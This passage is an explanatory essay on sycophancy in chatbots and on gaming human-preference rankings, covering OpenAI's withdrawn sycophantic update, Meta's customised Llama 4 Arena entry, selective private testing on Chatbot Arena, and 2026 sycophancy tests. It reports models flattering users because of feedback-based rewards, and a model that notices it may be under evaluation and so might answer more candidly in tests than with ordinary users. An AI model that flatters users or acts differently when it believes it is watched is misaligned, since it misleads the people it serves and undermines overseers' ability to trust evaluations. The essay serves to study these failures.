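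Much of this account is well established because OpenAI knows firsthand that it added the reward, which tests it ran, what the testers said and when it withdrew the model. Its explanation of the cause is an inference. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

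Separating the causes would have required training the same model with and without the ratings and measuring sycophancy in both. Neither account reports such an experiment, or any measurement of how sycophantic the update was. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so the recovery does not identify the cause. The explanation is still plausible because controlled experiments have found that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

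OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception, hallucination or personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Finally, it planned to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more. This last change deals most directly with the suspected cause, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and users can remain satisfied with an assistant that keeps telling them they are right.

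### Chatbot Arena as a target

Developers can also optimise a model for human votes without using those votes in the reward. Chatbot Arena's voters do not see which models they are comparing, which prevents them from favouring a famous company. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a model can still overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Llama 4 became the best-known case. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place in Arena's ranking. The downloadable version was a different model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, and its early analysis suggested that style and tone were an important factor in the votes. The downloadable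 version entered the ranking soon afterwards in 32nd place.

The gap shows that voters can rate two versions of one model very differently. Meta did not publish how it had trained the experimental version, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from optimising for votes. A high score from voters also does not prove that the experimental version was worse at other tasks.

Developers can also raise a score through selection alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that even a few led to large gains.

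This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of responses. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' measured scores. If ten identical models were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would overstate that model's quality by about 15 points on average.

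Arena rejected much of the criticism, replying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, that private tests help developers find the version people like best, and that the simulation treated real differences between models as an unfair advantage. Part of this dispute is about how much the variants really differ. If half of the variance in their scores is random error, about half of the winner's lead should disappear when new users vote. The other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters, though a company that can test ten variants is more likely to find one with such an advantage than a company that can test only one.

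Collecting new votes on the winning variant corrects only for the luck that helped it win. A company that picks the variant with the most votes is also optimising for the voters' shared tastes, such as their dislike of refusals, even if it never trains on the votes.

### Sycophancy tests in 2026

Developers now report on sycophancy when they release models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model it has since replaced, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

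The second result makes the first more informative, because a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on a test containing only false claims. Suppose half of the claims in a test are true, and a model's agreement with the false claims falls from 40% to 10% while its agreement with the true ones falls from 95% to 65%. Its sycophancy score has improved by 30 points, but it now wrongly disputes 35% of the true claims instead of 5%, and its overall accuracy is unchanged. Measuring both kinds of error, as Anthropic did with discouraging responses, can reveal this trade-off. Sonnet 5 showed only a small increase in discouraging responses, so its improvement probably did not come mainly from general disagreement.

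During tests, Sonnet 5 also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in an evaluation. A model that recognises a sycophancy test could answer more candidly than it would to an ordinary user. OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy because none tested for it, but even a sycophancy test may miss it if the model recognises the test. Comparing test results with samples of real conversations would show whether the improvement carries over to everyday use.
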